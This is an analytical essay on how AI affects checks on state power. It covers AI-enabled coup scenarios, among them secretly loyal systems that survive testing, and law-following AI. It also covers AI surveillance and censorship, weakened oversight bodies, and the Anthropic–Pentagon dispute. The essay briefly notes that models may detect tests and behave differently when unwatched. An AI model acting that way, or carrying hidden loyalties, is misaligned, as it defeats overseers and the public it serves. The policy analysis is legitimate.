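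An earlier secret order from Yoon was carried out. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court sentenced him to 23 years in prison, down from 30, for ordering drones into North Korea around October 2024 to create a pretext for martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). This fits the arithmetic above, though one case can't prove that a small secret operation is harder to stop than a large public one. Drones also have no pilot on board who might turn back.

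South Korean law still requires soldiers to obey their superiors' orders on duty. In June 2026 the defence ministry was considering a change that would have soldiers first object to a doubtful order and then allow them to refuse it in certain cases, according to Kim (2026) in the South Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo*.

### What changes when software does the work

Software controlling the airspace over Seoul might have required a reason for the flight, as Colonel Kim did. It might also have accepted a valid military code and cleared the helicopters in less than a second. Several of the people who mattered that night needed only an hour to doubt their orders, but AI can carry out an order before anyone has time to doubt it.

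Software also reduces the number of people a leader has to persuade. A hundred copies of one model tend to respond to an order in the same way, so if the model would carry out an unlawful order, there may be no copy that refuses. The legal officers in Seoul could object because commanders had to go through them. A commander with an AI legal adviser might stop consulting such officers long before anyone thought of replacing the soldiers.

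*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, adds that the friction of a large bureaucracy has always limited how far leaders could impose their will. Forms, meetings and slow departments also hold up good policies, so governments have ordinary reasons to get rid of them. A minister who only wanted to shorten the queue for passports could remove a check on the state without meaning to.

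AI systems also lack the fear of punishment that Kwak described. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for systems that are loyal to whoever directs them and obey the law only to keep that person out of trouble. It gives the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which damages the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it, because it is not a legal person. If the state were also immune from lawsuits, he might have nobody to sue.

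### The argument about AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Anyone who tries this today needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and advisers, the group could manage without them. Davidson also discusses the argument in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

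They describe three ways this could happen. In the first, a head of government or a military commander openly replaces staff with AI systems that answer only to that person. In the second, somebody who builds the systems gives them a secret loyalty that survives testing and adoption by another institution. In the third, a few people in an AI company or a government have exclusive access to systems that are better than any human at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and use those systems to gain power until nobody can stop them.

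Only the third depends on exclusive access. It assumes that a few projects will have the best AI, that people inside a project can put much of it to private use unnoticed, and that the rest of the world won't have comparable systems to defend itself with. Current leads of a few months are short by that standard, but the published figures leave out models that laboratories haven't released. A lead could also grow quickly if AI took over most AI research, which is why Davidson and his co-authors worry more about the future than the present.

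Sharing AI more widely would do much less about open replacement, because the danger there comes from control over state equipment and data. A president could use the same model as everyone else, as long as only the president's copy could command the drones and open the police files.

The argument also assumes that machines can supply the force. Today people still do most of this work, such as holding buildings, guarding prisoners and patrolling cities, and as long as it takes thousands of soldiers, they can refuse. An established government would also have to replace its staff gradually and in public, giving opponents time to object. The secret-loyalty route avoids this problem because the other institutions would install the systems themselves. It is also the hardest route to assess, since a lack of known cases could mean that nobody has tried it or that nobody has detected it.

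Making AI more obedient would not solve this problem because, as Forethought points out, a system that perfectly serves its user would be catastrophic if that user were staging a coup.

### Records, and refusal by design

Software may be easier to check than people in one respect, because AI systems usually produce a written trace of their reasoning and actions that other systems can search for anything suspicious. Investigators in Seoul had to piece together phone calls from testimony that still conflicts, whereas a log would have shown who gave which order and when.

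Forethought notes that government contracts with AI companies often require the company to retain no data, which leaves it unable to notice misuse. Ordinary users of Anthropic's Fable 5 had no such exemption from data retention. Although there are good reasons for secrecy in military work, under such a contract the company can investigate a student who asks about hacking but not an intelligence agency. Forethought proposes that the law require complete logs and that suspicious activity be flagged automatically to a court or a legislative committee.

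Developers can also build a system to decline unlawful orders. A minister could not threaten its career, pension or family, and refusing for the thousandth time would be no harder for it than refusing once. If it refuses reliably, having identical copies becomes an advantage, because a leader would find no copy that would obey. However, whoever controls the system could change its instructions, retrain it or replace it. Replacing a model might take an afternoon, whereas the Chinese army needed to find a new general after Xu refused.

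### Law-following AI and its hard cases

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design them to obey it. Such an agent would serve its user but refuse illegal orders, and it would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. Under this proposal, governments would be allowed to use only agents shown to follow the law, at least for sensitive work. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that officials should verify that agents follow the law before giving them any government power.

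The proposal relies on prevention because punishment works badly against governments. Officials often have legal immunity, the state pays their damages, and a president may pardon them. At a meeting of more than forty scholars, few disputed that liability would deter government AI even less than it deters human officials (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, 2026).

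Nobody has settled which laws an agent should follow. Obeying the constitution and the law against murder matters far more than obeying jaywalking laws, and an agent that strictly followed every law might be useless or oppressive. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore doubt that agents should always obey the law perfectly, and they add that legal systems need some disobedience to develop.

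Deciding who interprets the law is harder still. An agent that relied on its own reading might reach a strange conclusion and act on it in every office at once. It could instead predict how a court would rule, ignoring the chance of bribed judges or a pardon. But many rules that bind a government never reach a court. In the United States, the president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. If agents must accept these, a president could authorise almost anything by having a lawyer write a memo, but if agents may reject them, software can overrule an elected official. If courts have the last word, one judge's mistake could change the behaviour of every agent in the country. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges picked at random.

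In an emergency, an AI agent would have to decide whether an order is legal before any court could. South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled on martial law four months after President Yoon declared it. Some of its findings required judgement, such as whether the country faced a crisis comparable to war. Software could have checked others that night, including that ministers had not signed the declaration and that Yoon had not promptly notified the National Assembly. Orders to stop the Assembly from voting were illegal whether or not the declaration was valid, because the constitution gives the Assembly the right to end martial law.

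An AI agent could have a short list of acts it must refuse even in an emergency, such as blocking a legislature's vote or arresting judges on a leader's orders. In doubtful cases, it could object, record the objection and ask a second person, much like the procedure South Korea was considering for soldiers. That would take seconds, which is tolerable for an arrest but might not be for stopping a missile. A leader could also split an illegal operation into many lawful-looking orders and give each one to a different agent. Human staff can be misled in the same way, though they sometimes discuss their orders with each other.

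Lack of legal knowledge is probably no longer the main obstacle to law-following AI agents, since models went from no better than a B on law school exams in 2022 to several A+ grades in 2025. Reliability is a bigger problem. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the law could accommodate such agents but doubts that developers can make the behaviour last, because a system might follow the law during tests and break it when nobody is watching. Requiring AI to follow the law could also slow a government's adoption of it, which would do harm in a country whose state is already weak. O'Keefe and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant objection and leave it for later work.

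### What to ask about a particular agency

The first test of an agency is how many people must agree before it does something serious, such as arresting a person, cutting off a benefit or using force. The count should include only people who can stop the action. Ten clerks who watch a screen are a weaker check than one officer like Colonel Kim, whose approval the helicopters needed. The check is also weaker if the agency's head could replace those people the same evening. If the number has fallen from fifty to two since the agency adopted AI, the check has weakened even if nobody has misused the agency's power yet. Requiring two officials from different offices to approve the most serious actions would restore part of it.

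A test should also check who can change the system's instructions. A model that declines unlawful orders protects nobody if one person can edit that rule or switch to a model without it. The check should cover the supplier as well as the agency, since the supplier's engineers may be able to change the system without the agency knowing. It is a good sign if a change needs a second signature, takes effect after a delay and leaves a record.

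Finally, someone outside the chain of command has to be able to read the logs, and the agency's head must not be able to delete them or dismiss that person. If only the minister's office can open the logs, they may make things worse, because the minister could see which of the remaining staff had objected. Even with access, courts and legislatures may not have the staff to use what they receive.

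## Testing whether citizens could still organise under surveillance

On the night of martial law in Seoul, it took a crowd outside the National Assembly to slow the soldiers, and each person who came had to expect that others would come too. Citizens can check a government by acting together even if it doesn't need their money and its staff obey every order. Surveillance could remove this check by keeping crowds from forming.

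### Why protesters wait for each other

A protest that brings down a corrupt mayor helps everyone in town, including the people who stayed at home, but only the marchers risk arrest. Political scientists call this a collective-action problem. Many people would march if the crowd were big enough to hide in, so they wait to see what others do.

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will act alone, a second will act once one person has, a third once two have, and so on up to someone who will act only once 99 have. Each person's action prompts the next, so all 100 act. If the second person had needed to see two people act instead of one, only the first would have acted, even though opinion in the crowd would have been almost the same. Police could therefore stop this crowd by frightening one person, if they could identify the right person.

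People also need to find out how many others agree with them. East Germany had one of the most thorough secret police forces in history, but Leipzig's Monday demonstrations grew from a few thousand people in September 1989 to about 70,000 on 9 October. Each march showed people who had stayed at home that others shared their views.

Crowds offer safety because the police can't identify or prosecute everyone, but AI weakens that protection. *Protecting and Preserving Protest Dynamics for Responsible Analysis* (2026) warns that current systems can identify people in protest pictures and match them across platforms, so the police might contact a marcher long after the march. Cautious people will then want a larger crowd before joining, and some won't join a crowd of any size.

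### When one person decides to keep quiet

Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, model how watching changes what people say. Each person wants to express an amount of dissent δ, between 0 and 1. The authority tolerates dissent up to a level τ and punishes anything it sees above that. Its chance of seeing an act of dissent a is ν + (1 − ν)a, where ν is the strength of its surveillance, so louder acts are easier to notice. If the punishment has a fixed severity ψ, a person speaks her mind only when

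β(δ − τ) > ψ(ν + (1 − ν)δ)

Here β is her boldness. The left side is what she would lose by saying only what the authority tolerates, and the right side is the punishment she can expect for saying what she thinks.

Suppose a citizen has a δ of 0.5 and a boldness of 2, and faces a tolerance of 0.1 and a severity of 1. The left side is 0.8, so she speaks out as long as her chance of being seen is below 80 per cent. If ν is 0.2, that chance is 60 per cent and she speaks out. If ν rises to 0.7, it is 85 per cent and she limits herself to what the authority tolerates, although the rules and the punishment are the same as before.

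The authority does best by tolerating no dissent, seeing everything and threatening a punishment so severe that everybody keeps quiet. It then never has to punish anyone. The absence of political arrests therefore doesn't show whether a country is very free or very closely watched.

Few governments could impose such a policy at once, so Daymude and colleagues also simulated an authority that changed its policy in small random steps and kept the changes that left it better off. In one run with 100,000 people, the authority first became more tolerant, because punishing nearly everyone was a heavy burden, and by about round 250 it allowed all dissent (a round stands for days or weeks). Over the next 500 rounds it tightened its policy again, and people gave up a little more of their dissent at each step. Whether and how quickly an authority got this far depended heavily on how much punishment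 people would bear early on, because a bold population made strict policies too burdensome.

The model assumes that punishing people is a burden on the authority but watching them is not. That would have been a strange assumption in 1989, but it is reasonable for AI surveillance. The bigger omission is that people in the model don't respond to what others do. In Granovetter's account of crowds, each person who falls silent also gives others less reason to speak, so real surveillance could silence more people than the model predicts. But a march that has already started could survive surveillance that would have stopped each marcher from protesting alone.

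Some evidence suggests that people react to being watched. Daymude and colleagues cite a study of Wikipedia, which found that traffic to articles on privacy-sensitive subjects fell immediately after the 2013 revelations about online surveillance by the NSA, although no law had changed and nobody had been arrested for reading. Another study found that after Hong Kong's national security law, Twitter users there deleted accounts and old posts and moved away from political subjects. Punishments had also changed in Hong Kong, so the effect of surveillance is harder to isolate.

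### What it costs to read everything

Governments can only regulate what they can measure, so they have long kept records such as birth registers and tax returns. Bullock and colleagues cite the recent shift from cash to electronic payments, which made more of the economy visible to the state and helped to suppress black markets in countries such as India. But a record helps the state only if somebody can use it. By 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of 16 million, and more than 100 kilometres of files. It had too few staff to study most of them.

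A rough calculation shows how AI changes this. Suppose a city of a million people sends 40 million messages a day, averaging 20 words each, or 800 million words in total. A human analyst reads 250 words a minute and costs $20 an hour. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text equal to about three-quarters of a word. In 2025, they charged about 10 cents per million tokens for text sent to their smallest models and about $3 for some of their strong ones. The table uses these two prices.

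| Reader | Work for one day's messages | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Human analysts | 53,000 hours, or about 6,700 people on eight-hour shifts | $1.07 million |
| Small model | 1.07 billion tokens | $107 |
| Strong model | 1.07 billion tokens | $3,200 |

The cost might be several times higher with the model's instructions and written verdicts included, and the number of messages is a guess. But the small model is 10,000 times cheaper than the analysts, so neither uncertainty matters much. A mid-sized police force could pay for it with a small part of its budget.

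Acting on the results costs more. If the model wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, it would produce 40,000 false alarms a day. At three minutes each, checking them would take 250 people. That is only 1/27 of the original workforce, and a stronger model could discard most of the false alarms before a person saw them. A government willing to harass innocent people could skip the checks.

The calculation also assumes that the police already have the messages. Surveillance used to be limited mostly by the cost of analysis. Once analysis is nearly free, the remaining limits are whether the state can get the data and what it is allowed to do with them.

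### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) provide the best measurement of AI's effect on protest in their paper *AI-tocracy*. They used a global database of news reports to count 9,267 episodes of political unrest (protests, demands and threats) in China from 2014 to 2020. They also searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 in which public security bodies bought from facial-recognition firms. In one contract, police in Heilongjiang province asked for a system covering at least 30 million people.

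The first result is that local police buy this AI technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government, rose by one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, but they rose very little before the unrest. These police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks.

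Testing whether the purchases worked was harder because police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather. On days when people were protesting somewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain affected whether others protested locally, but police don't buy cameras because of a particular storm. The researchers tested whether weather that favoured protest produced less unrest in places that already had more facial recognition.

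A one-standard-deviation increase in the technology cut the effect of the weather on unrest by a quarter, and facial recognition combined with new cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone didn't suppress unrest, which fits the idea that analysis was the limiting factor. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so the result probably isn't explained only by some places being richer or better run.

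The figure of a quarter is uncertain. In the main version of the test, the margin of error runs from roughly zero to about half. The purchases, unlike the weather, weren't random, so some unmeasured difference between prefectures could still explain part of the result. The news reports also cover only a small part of Chinese unrest. A sociologist at Tsinghua University estimated that there were 180,000 "mass incidents" in 2010 alone. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. The study shows that a tool from before the current generation of AI probably reduced protest moderately in a country that already punished protesters.

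It also found that within two years of their first police contract after an episode of unrest, firms had produced about 10 more software products each, an increase of 49 per cent. Many of these products were for commercial customers, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting. Governments elsewhere can therefore buy tools that Chinese police budgets helped to develop.

### What the censors take down

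Governments can also stop a crowd from forming by hiding the news that others are gathering. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, then checked whether each one had disappeared. Of 3.7 million posts on 85 subjects, they studied about 127,000 in detail. Censors had removed about 13 per cent.

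Researchers found 87 sudden bursts of discussion and identified the event behind each one. When the event involved protest or might lead to one, censors removed about 80 per cent of the posts that took a side, whether for or against the government. When the topic was a sensitive policy with no potential for protest, such as the one-child policy, they removed about 10 per cent. One surviving post described a city government as "shameless with greed" and said its officials all had mistresses. But censors deleted posts about a false rumour that salt protected people from radiation, because it had sent crowds out to buy salt. They also deleted local posts supporting an environmental campaigner, even though the central government backed the campaigner.

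King and colleagues concluded that the Chinese government would tolerate embarrassment but not people organising outside its control. They later ran experiments in which they wrote their own posts and set up a social media site in China, and these led to the same conclusion, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* (2013).

Other scholars disagree about why the party censors posts. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts King and colleagues' explanation with the view that the party bans news that directly threatens its legitimacy. In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) re-examined the claim that the government tolerates criticism, given that it asks the public to comment on policies. If officials invited criticism of a policy, leaving it online is weak evidence of how they treat criticism they didn't ask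 for. King and colleagues also couldn't see posts that people never wrote, posts that filters blocked before publication, or arrests of bloggers. Their finding about protest posts is therefore stronger than their finding that criticism is safe.

### What has changed since those studies

In 2011 censors mostly read posts by hand. Websites employed up to 1,000 of them each, and the country had an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 internet police. Censors usually took up to a day to remove a post, and King and colleagues could study the censorship only because their software was faster.

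*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that AI systems now scan posts, flag violations and delete banned material within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell such systems to smaller companies, which are legally required to censor their users. An outsider trying to repeat the 2011 study would probably miss many posts deleted before the first download, so the public now knows less about what the censors want.

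A leaked dataset gives a partial view of AI censorship in China. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports that it holds 133,000 items with instructions for an AI to sort content. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) found 38 categories in it, from sport and culture to politics, and the three marked most urgent match the state's interests rather than commercial ones. The system looks like a tool for monitoring opinion as well as deleting it.

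The censors also block private messages. In September 2025, a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and immortality. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes how a user of WeChat, China's main messaging app, joked about it to a colleague, who never received the message.

Law, an exiled Hong Kong activist, thinks AI censorship has a built-in weakness, because the more a state represses speech, the fewer examples of dissent its systems have to learn from. People also invent puns and symbols that no system has seen, such as the blank sheets of paper that protesters held up against China's Covid restrictions. Ryan and colleagues found over 100 job advertisements for human censors, which suggests that companies still need people to judge difficult cases, but the researchers expect that need to shrink. Newer language models learn from text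 across the internet and can often work out an unfamiliar joke from its context, so I don't expect wordplay to protect people for long.

China is developing models to monitor speech in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, languages that commercial models handle less well. Speakers had some privacy because few analysts understood them, and they could lose it. China is also putting AI into police work, courts and prisons, and encouraging courts to let it recommend sentences. In Daymude and colleagues' simulation, the authority backed down at first because punishing people used up its resources. If AI also reduces the resources needed for prosecution, bold citizens will have less power to deter the government.

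### What citizens gain

Encryption is the citizens' strongest tool. If only the phones at each end can decrypt a message, the city in the example above has no readable messages to send the police, whatever model they have. Unlike most defences, encryption doesn't require citizens to have AI as good as the government's. But it hides only what people write. Phone companies and apps may still record who contacted whom and where the phones were. If twelve tenants meet in the same flat every Tuesday, their phones' locations can reveal the group even if they never message each other.

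Encryption also can't protect a group if one member is careless or informs on the others. If each of twelve people has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing the group, the chance that at least one of them does is 46 per cent. With 30 people it is 79 per cent. Larger groups are therefore harder to keep secret, although their size makes them stronger in public. Better AI hacking tools could raise these figures, since breaking into a single phone would expose every conversation on it.

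Activists seldom rely on secrecy alone. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026), a study of Ugandans protesting against an oil pipeline, cites earlier research in which Russian activists used public accounts to reach supporters and encrypted channels for sensitive discussions. Belonging to an organisation exposed activists to surveillance but also taught them how to avoid it. South African activists held their own lessons on the state's methods.

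AI could help small groups in more ordinary ways. A tenants' association could use it to translate a leaflet into six languages, draft an appeal, find the deadline for objecting to a demolition or compare a landlord's court records. These jobs once required a lawyer or a paid organiser. Bullock and colleagues think AI agents could also coordinate thousands of people and negotiate agreements between groups that could never have afforded the talks. But the evidence for these gains is much thinner than for surveillance and consists mostly of proposals and examples.

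A group also has to trust the AI assistant it uses. China's AI rules prohibit material that undermines state power. They require companies to screen training data for illegal or undesirable material, and to test each model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. An assistant there may refuse to help a citizen plan a protest, and its provider may keep a record of her request. Running an open-weight model on her own computer avoids that record, although a Chinese model might still refuse.

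Citizens can also use AI to watch officials. Forethought proposes software that tracks government orders and purchases, files freedom of information requests in bulk, and publishes what it finds. Similar methods already work on a small scale. Beraja and colleagues built their study from contracts the Chinese government had published, and Ryan and colleagues used procurement documents and job advertisements. But governments can stop publishing such records, and classified work leaves few of them.

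Bullock and colleagues expect this contest, a legibility arms race. Electronic payments exposed people's finances, then cryptocurrencies gave some people a new way to hide theirs. AI could adapt encryption to new threats or analyse data without decrypting them. These methods would also hide criminals, so Bullock and colleagues suggest legal procedures for breaking privacy in defined cases. Convincing fakes will also increase demand for proof that a person online is real, and systems that provide this proof could end anonymity.

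I doubt that governments and citizens will adapt at the same speed. A government can adopt better analysis in one office and apply it to years of stored records, including messages people sent when they thought nobody would read them. Citizens have to change the habits of everyone in the group, and they can't take back what the state already has. Their position improves most when the apps they already use have protection built in, as many messaging services now do with encryption. In an autocracy, the government can ban those apps or force the companies that run them to cooperate. So AI probably widens the gap in power between state and citizens more in countries where it was already wide.

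### Where the law sets the limit

In a democracy, the law is mostly what stops the police from reading everyone's messages. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location history from a phone company. A 1986 law restricts what phone and internet companies may hand over. But neither rule clearly covers data brokers, which collect information from apps and other companies and sell it. Agencies have used this gap, known as the data-broker loophole, to buy location data without a warrant, arguing that anyone else could buy the same data.

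Before AI, the labour needed to search the data limited how much the loophole could be used. A file with billions of phone locations is hard to search by hand, but a model could pick out the phones that were at a rally, trace each one to a home address and match the addresses to names. Broker data also get around encryption, because they show where people went even if their messages can't be read.

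The House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would close the loophole, in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Forethought still listed closing the loophole as work to be done in 2026.

The debate has since become linked to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the NSA collect the messages of foreigners abroad, including what Americans write to them. The FBI could search the collection for Americans without a warrant, and Daymude and colleagues put the number of such searches at four million between 2020 and 2023. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after President Trump tied its renewal to a voting bill that could not pass, according to Techdirt.

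The lapse of Section 702 changed less than it seems. Shortly beforehand, Baratta (2026) reported in *Pulte or Not, the Surveillance State Won't Stop* that the powers would stay in place for another year regardless, because the surveillance court approves the programme a year at a time and an approval can outlast the law behind it. The lapse also didn't affect the buying of data from brokers, which never depended on Section 702.

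Reformers still see a chance to change the law. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) that Congress could now fix the loopholes without a deadline pushing it to renew the law unchanged. Baratta wrote in *Reclaiming the Majority Is One Way to End Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) that winning either chamber might let Democrats force votes on privacy, but called the fight uphill. Goitein still considered reform overdue in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* (2026), which the Brennan Center last updated in October.

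Closing the loophole would not affect records that governments already hold. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) notes that US immigration officers used facial recognition to search driver's licence databases for undocumented immigrants. The drivers had supplied their photographs to get a licence, so no agency had to buy them. An AI supplier may refuse to let its model do such work, but its refusal does not bind other suppliers. A rule requiring a warrant to search for a person, however the agency got the data, would cover licence photographs, broker files and intercepted messages. It would also regulate analysis directly, now that cost no longer limits it.

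## Testing whether oversight bodies could keep up

A rule requiring police to get a warrant before searching for a person protects nobody if judges never hear about the searches. Someone outside the executive has to find out what officials did, decide whether it was lawful and enforce the decision. Legislatures, courts, auditors and the press share this work, and they all start out knowing less than the people they are checking.

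### Patrols and alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for a legislature to oversee agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators or their auditors check a sample of an agency's work for violations, as when an auditor pulls 200 files from a benefits office. In "fire alarm" oversight, citizens and organised groups look for violations themselves, using rights such as seeing a decision, appealing against it or suing, and legislators act when somebody complains. A claimant's appeal against a refusal of benefits is one such alarm.

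McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress sensibly preferred alarms. Patrols use up time on decisions that harmed nobody, while responding to an alarm takes legislators little effort and earns them thanks from the people they help. Their argument depends on people noticing when an agency harms them and knowing which agency did it. That is reasonable to expect with a farm subsidy but not with secret surveillance.

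Courts rely almost entirely on other people to report problems, because a judge can't open a case until somebody brings one. Reporters can routinely check public records, but many of the big stories about secret programmes began with an insider who talked.

### How inspection falls behind

Suppose a benefits agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, 50 of them unlawful, and auditors have time to read 2,000 chosen at random, or 2 per cent. Their chance of finding at least one unlawful decision is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent. AI then lets the agency make 10 million decisions a year, while the auditors still read 2,000. If unlawful decisions rise in proportion, to 5,000, the auditors' chance of finding one hardly changes. But if a minister uses the system against 50 chosen opponents and everyone else is treated correctly, the chance falls to 1 per cent. Random inspection can still catch a faulty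 system, but it will probably miss abuse aimed at a few people.

The auditors also have to understand what they find. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of the leading AI companies. The sentencing program COMPAS predicts reoffending no better than untrained volunteers, so a trained reviewer could assess it if its maker disclosed how it worked. Recent frontier models can detect a test and change their behaviour, and Rost argues that even full access to their weights and training logs doesn't solve that problem. Rost was the only person to rate the cases, and accepts that the comparison can't separate the effect of more capable AI from the effect of weaker institutions.

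One of the six cases, the US Food and Drug Administration, is encouraging. The agency has authorised over 1,250 medical devices that use AI, and Rost gives it the top rating for accountability. It reviews devices before sale, publishes reports of harm and can order a recall. Legislative auditors usually have much weaker powers over a ministry's software, since they can only recommend that the ministry stop using it.

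Secrecy is another problem, because the executive often controls the evidence. When the US Senate's intelligence committee investigated the CIA's torture of prisoners, its staff spent years reading more than six million pages in a building the CIA provided, on computers the CIA had set up. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, said that the agency had removed hundreds of documents after handing them over. In 2014 the CIA's own inspector general found that its employees had improperly searched the committee's files. At the prices used above for reading a city's messages, an AI model could read six million pages for between $240 and $7,200. This would have saved the Senate staff years of work, but the CIA could still have removed the documents before the model read them.

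### Complaints that nobody can make

In February 2013 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups to Section 702 surveillance, because they couldn't show that the government had collected their messages. The programme was secret, so hardly anybody could have shown this. That June the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden broke the law by giving newspapers classified documents, including a court order covering the phone records of one company's customers. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer, so it could now show that its records had been collected, and it sued. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the phone programme had gone beyond what the law allowed.

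AI could make ordinary harms as hard to notice as secret ones. A traveller whom software picks out for extra searches sees the search but not the score that led to it. A small business that loses a contract may not learn that a model ranked it, or what data the model used. These people can't tell whether they were treated unfairly, so they don't complain, and legislators who wait for complaints will conclude that nothing is wrong.

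Alarms also work less well when the government acts quickly. Years later, a court can still refund a fine, but it can't reverse the effect that an arrest on the eve of an election had on the vote. Judges can order a temporary halt within days if someone gets to them in time, but they are often reluctant to do so when the government cites national security.

### Counting the overseers

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, is the main body for routine oversight in Washington. GAO's budget tables show its staff falling from 3,556 to 3,353 and then 3,210 over three successive budget years, a cut of about a tenth. Its total budget stays just above $900 million, or roughly $1 for every $7,700 the federal government spends. The table compares these numbers with rounded figures for other bodies.

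| Body | Size | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | 3,210 staff | About 2 million federal civilian employees, plus the armed forces |
| Committees of Congress | About 2,000 staff in the mid-2010s, down from over 3,000 around 1980 | The whole executive, besides writing laws |
| US surveillance court | 11 judges, who also sit in other courts | Secret surveillance by the NSA and FBI |
| UK National Audit Office | About 1,000 staff | About half a million civil servants |
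| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | 9 members of Parliament, with a small staff | The British intelligence agencies |

Britain has about one auditor for every 500 civil servants, and the United States has about one for every 620. These ratios are a poor guide to the oversight of secret work, for which both countries rely on a handful of people. In 2025 Britain's intelligence oversight committee complained that its staff still belonged to the Cabinet Office, a department whose intelligence work the committee oversees.

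The executive branch uses AI on a far larger scale than the bodies that oversee it. The Pentagon offered its GenAI.mil platform to about 3 million people when it launched in December 2025. A few months earlier, the House of Representatives had announced a trial of Microsoft's Copilot for up to 6,000 staff, a substantial share of its workforce. Congressional staff can probably draft a letter as quickly as Pentagon staff can, but they can't run the model on the Pentagon's records. Courts have had more trouble adopting AI. In 2025, two federal judges admitted that error-filled rulings from their chambers had come from staff using it.

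Much of the supervision of government AI takes place inside the executive branch. In July 2025 GAO counted 94 government-wide AI requirements and ten oversight and advisory groups, and all ten groups were in the executive branch. Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, are more independent, and Third Way's *Fraud Watchdogs* counts 74 of their offices established by law. But on 24 January 2025, according to House Oversight Democrats (2025), more than a dozen inspectors general received an email firing them immediately. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and substantive reasons before removing an inspector general. Eight of those fired sued, and that September a judge found the removals unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight.

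GAO's independence also has a weak point, because the president nominates its head, though the Senate must confirm the choice. The previous head left at the end of 2025, and an acting head was in charge when the Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Conduct Oversight of GAO during Its Leadership Transition* (2026) appeared in February.

### A supplier as a check

The company that makes a government's AI can sometimes check its use in ways an oversight body can't, because the company knows the system and can refuse to sell it. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the main test of this so far.

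According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

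That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was never written to address.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any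 business with the company. On 4 March Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

The Pentagon made its written case in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation and that the company wanted a role in approving operations. It based the second claim on Anthropic's offer to grant exceptions to its bans if the Pentagon called in real time. A government has good reason to dislike that arrangement, because a commander under fire doesn't want to wait for a supplier's approval.

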